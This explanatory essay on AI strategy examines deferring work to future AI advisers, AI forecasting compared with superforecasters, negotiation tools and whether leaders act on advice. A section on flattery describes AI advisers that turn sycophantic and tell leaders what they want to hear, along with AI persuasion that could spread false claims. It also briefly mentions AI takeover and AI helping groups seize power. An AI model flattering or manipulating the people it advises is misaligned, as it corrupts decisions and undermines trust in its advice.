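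MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this objection in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and accept part of it. For example, if AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, there is little point in spending more today on searching for drugs by hand. The objection also weakens the argument from speed, because the AI that speeds up weapons research could also speed up advice.

But the dilemma assumes that aligned AI will be available to help before the problem arises, and that the people who control it will want the problem solved. A superintelligence perfectly aligned with a dictator, for example, would be very good at keeping the dictator in power.

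### Decisions that cannot wait

Some problems will come before AI is good enough to solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a small group that uses moderately advanced AI to seize a country or an AI company. If the group succeeds, it will also control the superintelligence that comes later, so nobody else can use that system to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive before AI takeover does, since AI systems could seize power more easily with help from people who already have some.

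People can sometimes postpone a decision until AI advisers can help with it. For instance, a temporary limit on missions beyond the Solar System would give people time to ask a superintelligence how to govern settlement there. But governments would have to agree on the limit early, so somebody must act now to make the delay possible.

In other cases, the chance to deal with a problem comes well before the problem itself. Governments are now forming the norms and laws on autonomous weapons, and these could affect how many drones armies build years later. By the time a superintelligence could advise on the rules, armies might have organised themselves around the weapons and be unwilling to give them up.

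Long lead times cause a similar difficulty. Treaties take years to negotiate, partly because people have to consult and persuade one another, and better advice would shorten only some of that work. Whoever wins the American presidential election of November 2028 will normally govern until January 2033. If an intelligence explosion happened in between, voters would have chosen the president before they knew what the job involved. The president would also have to understand the advice, and might have no time to learn the background once events were moving quickly.

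Finally, some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. They think a government would value a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources more than a 20% chance of controlling everything.

The average share is 20% in both cases, so the preference depends on how much a government gains from each increase in its share. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so a government needs four times as much to be twice as well off. Everything is then worth 1, a sure 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2. The weaker state, B, would accept as little as a sure 4%, because √0.04 is also 0.2.

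The stronger state, A, has an 80% chance of winning, which is worth 0.8 to it. A sure 64% is worth just as much, so A can afford to give up as much as 36%:

| | Before the race is decided | After A has won |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest share A would accept | 64% | 100% |
| Smallest share B would accept | 4% | Any share at all |
| Shares for B that leave both better off | Between 4% and 36% | None |

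The square root is only an example, but the bargain depends on both governments having such preferences. If a government cares mainly about being supreme, 20% may be worth almost nothing to it, and it will prefer to gamble. Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If A thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, it will offer at most 19%, while B will demand at least 25% if it thinks its chance is 50%. Both might still want an agreement, but no division would satisfy them.

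Even a bargain that both sides like may not hold, because the winner will no longer need the loser's consent. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope AI could help make such promises binding. But if the necessary technology arrives only with superintelligence, the winner may already be known by then. Governments would therefore need to work on verification well before they could use it.

### How much can still wait

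Some AI strategy researchers accept these exceptions and defend a milder form of deferral. They would postpone detailed work on questions such as how to divide up galaxies or which laws should govern superintelligent agents. AI may eventually do more than 100 times as much research on these questions as people can today, so present work would add very little unless it informed a decision made before then. They would still do a little work on each question now in case they have misjudged the timing.

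The philosopher Toby Ord agrees with this reasoning when people can be certain that the later research will come in time, but he thinks they rarely can be. If there is a 50% chance that AI will make today's work on a question unnecessary, the expected value of that work falls by about half. Someone who is more than twice as good at that question as at any urgent one should therefore still work on it.

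Ord also considers how a whole field should divide its time. Suppose that the value of research on a question rises with the logarithm of the work done, so that the second hundred hours are worth less than the first. The best division between equally important questions is then:

**work on a question ∝ 1 − chance that AI will make the work unnecessary**

If 100 people are working on a question that cannot wait, 50 should work on an equally important question that AI has a 50% chance of taking over. Even if that chance were 90%, ten people should work on it, which is far more than a token effort.

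Much of the disagreement is about whether the chance of having good AI advice in time can be higher than 90%. Ord thinks it seldom is, because outsiders may not have access to the best AI, people may need the answer early in order to persuade others, and AI may become excellent at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophy. Defenders of deferral reply that some questions will come up so late that AI help is almost certain to be available by then. Before the Industrial Revolution, someone could have safely predicted that people would think much harder about space before anyone went to the Moon.

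The proposal is convincing for purely intellectual questions that nobody needs to settle soon, but less so for institutions and treaties, which need consent as well as good ideas. A superintelligence might write an excellent treaty in a minute, but the 110 members of the UN's space committee would still have to accept it.

### Building the advisers early

Another response to the dilemma is to get help from AI sooner. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes building tools that help people anticipate problems, reach agreements and defend against particular dangers, instead of waiting for companies to do so. Developers could collect examples of past errors to train AI on, write tests that measure the quality of advice, and persuade AI companies to reserve computing power for the most useful tools.

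Forethought expects companies to build the most profitable tools anyway, so extra effort might bring these forward by only weeks or months, though it could bring less profitable tools forward by years. Even a few months could matter. If a dangerous ability would appear in June and the defence against it in August, speeding up the defence by three months would make it arrive first.

When AI is improving quickly, a few months also bring a lot of progress. If AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse project, it more than doubles in three months and grows fivefold in six. A government that starts using a tool six months late would be using an adviser from when the world had a fifth as much AI research effort.

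One advantage of this plan is that a single organisation can carry it out, for example by building a better forecasting tool, whereas slowing a dangerous technology often requires rivals to agree. A disadvantage is that work on useful applications might also speed up AI in general.

*Design sketches for a more sensible world*, a series that Forethought helped to write, describes what the tools might look like. An official could type a question and get a probability from an expert-level forecaster as easily as running a web search. Other tools would prepare briefings for a particular decision, or warn people in real time when they were about to do something they might regret.

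Some of the obstacles have little to do with AI. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, American and British civil servants who handle sensitive work cannot easily use the best models available to the public. Governments could change their purchasing and security rules now, and train their staff before a crisis.

### How AI compares with the best human forecasters

Forecasting is the easiest of these abilities to test, because people can compare a forecast with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is:

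**(forecast probability − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and says so, the expected score is 0.21, but exaggerating to 100% raises it to 0.30.

Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good forecasting records. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

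In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, based on a test that the institute runs. On 5 September, for the first time, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth.

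These systems are mostly ordinary language models with extra software that guides them through a long research process. Some have models from different companies investigate parts of a question and then debate the answer. Scott Alexander, a blogger, tried one for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He asked whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system started three assistant agents, read at least 16 websites and within five minutes gave a probability of 7%, with reasons.

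*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes speed and thoroughness as AI's great advantage. A model can do research in half an hour that would take a human forecaster a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. But such systems are sometimes too confident, and they sometimes misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters notice.

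Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity because ForecastBench compares new AI systems with superforecasters who answered their questions in 2024. The institute uses statistics to compare the two groups, and this becomes less reliable as time passes. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the objection is sound. Good Judgment's earlier *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that most of the questions with known answers concerned the near future.

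Another difficulty comes from the questions. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ForecastBench uses some questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others generated from databases. For the market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026) examined the results up to 11 August and found that none of the 527 forecasters reliably did better than this price. The two that came closest were the superforecasters' median answer and an AI system.

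The word "reliably" matters because if 527 forecasters were all exactly as good as the market price, chance alone would make about 26 of them look better by the usual 5% standard. An AI system that matches superforecasters on these questions may get much of its score from using market prices, and a government facing a new kind of crisis may not have a market price to use.

Stories of huge winnings are weaker evidence of skill than the results of a public tournament. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. A gambler who staked everything on each toss of a fair coin would need about 16 wins in a row to do the same, a chance of roughly 1 in 65,000. Among a million such gamblers, about 15 would succeed. This does not show that the founder was merely lucky.

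AI systems are therefore probably about as good as the best humans at ordinary short-term questions, though it is too early to be sure they are better.

### The questions that governments need to answer

A government usually wants to know what will happen if it takes a particular action. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year before the paper, and AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary forecasting questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. They are preparing a better test.

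Even an accurate answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose a model finds that countries usually have many deaths in the month after ordering a lockdown. That may be because governments order lockdowns when an epidemic is already severe. A minister needs to know how many people will die with a lockdown and how many will die without one, but can observe only one of these outcomes.

Questions about catastrophe are harder still because catastrophes are rare. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a disaster this year at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If nothing happens, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, both excellent. A year without a disaster is only 1.1 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second. If the risk were the same each year, it would take about 24 years without a disaster for that ratio to reach ten.

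An AI adviser can therefore build an excellent record on elections and oil prices without showing that its estimates of existential risk are any good. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that trust might carry over from questions whose answers people can check to those whose answers they can't. That is reasonable if similar reasoning works for both. But a model trained on frequent events could have a serious fault that appears only in unusual ones, and nobody would find it until they were relying on the model for the most important decisions.

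### Help with negotiation

AI might also help governments reach agreements. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* describes a system in which each side would tell a neutral AI its private limits, and the AI would search for a deal both could accept. It could then delete the private information and release only the deal. This would help governments that fear looking weak if they make the first concession.

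Suppose that in the earlier bargain over superintelligence, A would give up at most 19% and B would accept no less than 16%. Neither wants to reveal its limit, so they might argue for months without finding the narrow range that suits both, while a system they both trusted could find it immediately.

Confidentiality protects an honest government from embarrassment, but each side still has a reason to lie. B may get a better deal by telling the system that it needs 18%, but if A claims that it can give only 17%, the system will report that no deal exists. China would also have good reason to distrust a mediator built by an American company, and the United States would distrust a Chinese one.

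Success is also hard to measure. Researchers can ask whether people accept a proposal or feel that the process was fair, but an agreement that pleases everyone at first may collapse a year later. Agreement among volunteers discussing public policy would also be weak evidence that governments could agree when they suspect each other of building decisive weapons.

AI may be more useful after a deal, as an inspector. It could examine records from a rival's data centre and report only whether the rival had broken the agreement, without revealing its secrets. Both sides would first have to make sure that nobody had tampered with the AI.

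### Whether leaders would use better advice

Accurate forecasts improve decisions only if someone acts on them. *Tetlock Among the Machines* suggests that getting people to act on forecasts may now be harder than making the forecasts accurate. Anyone who chooses an action already has a forecast of what it will do, even if they never state it as a probability. An adviser who supplies a number has to compete with that forecast.

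Forecasters also answer the questions people give them, but some of the worst mistakes come from failing to ask the right question. British ministers already had a worst-case estimate for COVID-19 in February 2020, and a more exact percentage might have made little difference. They needed to ask how long they had before hospitals filled up.

AI could help with this too. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says that the most advanced models can now come up with their own questions. Mantic has worked for the British government, so officials have some interest in such tools. But hedge funds, which can turn a good forecast into money almost at once, are usually the quickest buyers, according to Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky.

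A politician often gains less from being right, because acting on a forecast may mean making an unpopular decision today to prevent a disaster that voters will never see. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but choose advisers largely for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology. Better forecasts also wouldn't remove a company's incentive to race its rivals.

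Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI adviser can recognise 40% of a government's serious mistakes in advance, but ministers act on only a quarter of its warnings. It would then prevent 10% of the mistakes. Doubling the share it recognises would raise this to 20%, while persuading ministers to act on three quarters of its warnings would raise it to 30%. If the real figures are similar, more of the effort should go into how officials use advice and less into improving the forecasts.

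Leaders could decide beforehand how they will respond to a specific warning. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing on a clear sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as the automation of half the work of machine learning researchers. Without one, each advance might look too small to justify a change of plan. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking serious alerts is a similar rule. Such a rule is easier to follow than a probability, but someone still has to judge whether its condition is met, and leaders can abandon it when it becomes inconvenient.

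### Flattery and persuasion

An AI adviser could also make decisions worse. Many users like to be told that they are right, so a model that learns from their approval may become sycophantic. If Kennedy had consulted such an adviser on the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, it might have given him excellent arguments for the air strike he already favoured.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to favour honest models because users will want advice they can rely on. This is plausible for an investor, who soon loses money by following bad advice, but less so for a head of government, who may wait years to see the result and can then blame someone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse also observe that officials choose loyal advisers, which is another reason to doubt that political leaders would favour honest models.

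Even an adviser that never flatters anyone could have too much influence. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. A system that can do this might also be able to convince people of false claims, and the organisations that already spend about ten billion dollars a year on propaganda have a strong reason to try.

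People might react by distrusting every argument from AI, which would make them harder to deceive but would also lead them to ignore good advice. A minister might have two AI advisers that disagreed, each arguing better than any human, and have no way to tell which was right. The minister would probably choose the one whose conclusion they preferred.

Developers can train advisers to challenge their users and present the best case against a plan. The design sketches include tests that would compare how well AI systems avoid flattery and manipulation. A government could also consult models from several companies, though these may share the same faults if they learned from similar data. The most useful protection is probably a public record of each adviser's forecasts, because an adviser that always agrees with its user will often be wrong about things people can check. As with catastrophes,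 such a record helps little with questions whose answers come too late.

### Who gets the advice

The benefits also depend on who has the best advisers. If only the leaders of AI companies or one government had superintelligent advice, others would find it hard to hold them to account. Veselovsky told reporters that he was "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better systems. On a smaller scale, he expects AI to dominate betting markets so completely that ordinary people soon won't be able to make money there.

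*The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are currently only about six months behind the best specialised forecasting systems. That is reassuring while AI progress is fairly slow, but during an intelligence explosion, six months could be long enough for a group with better advice to gain a permanent advantage.

Wider access has its own dangers. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small clique gain power at everyone else's expense. Conspirators, like diplomats, must find allies, agree on how to divide the gains and trust one another to keep their promises. Technology that makes promises binding could also let a group prove that it would carry out a threat of terrible harm.

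In an interview for Forethought, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discuss whether such tools would do more for healthy cooperation or for collusion. One way to favour cooperation is to begin with tools that help large groups and support public scrutiny. Software that helps thousands of citizens find where they agree is of little use to ten people planning a coup, and a tool that lets the public check how an agency uses its powers makes secret abuse harder. Developers can also train advisers to refuse to help anyone seize power, as MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend. This would protect people only if those trying to seize power could not obtain another model that would help them.

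Forethought mainly replies that tools for forecasting and negotiation are coming anyway, so careful developers should build them early and influence how others design and use them. This is a good reason to start with applications whose mistakes people can notice and correct, such as briefings and public forecasts. It is a much weaker reason to use AI early to enforce treaties or make promises nobody can withdraw, because an error in these uses could bind people long after a better adviser had identified it.
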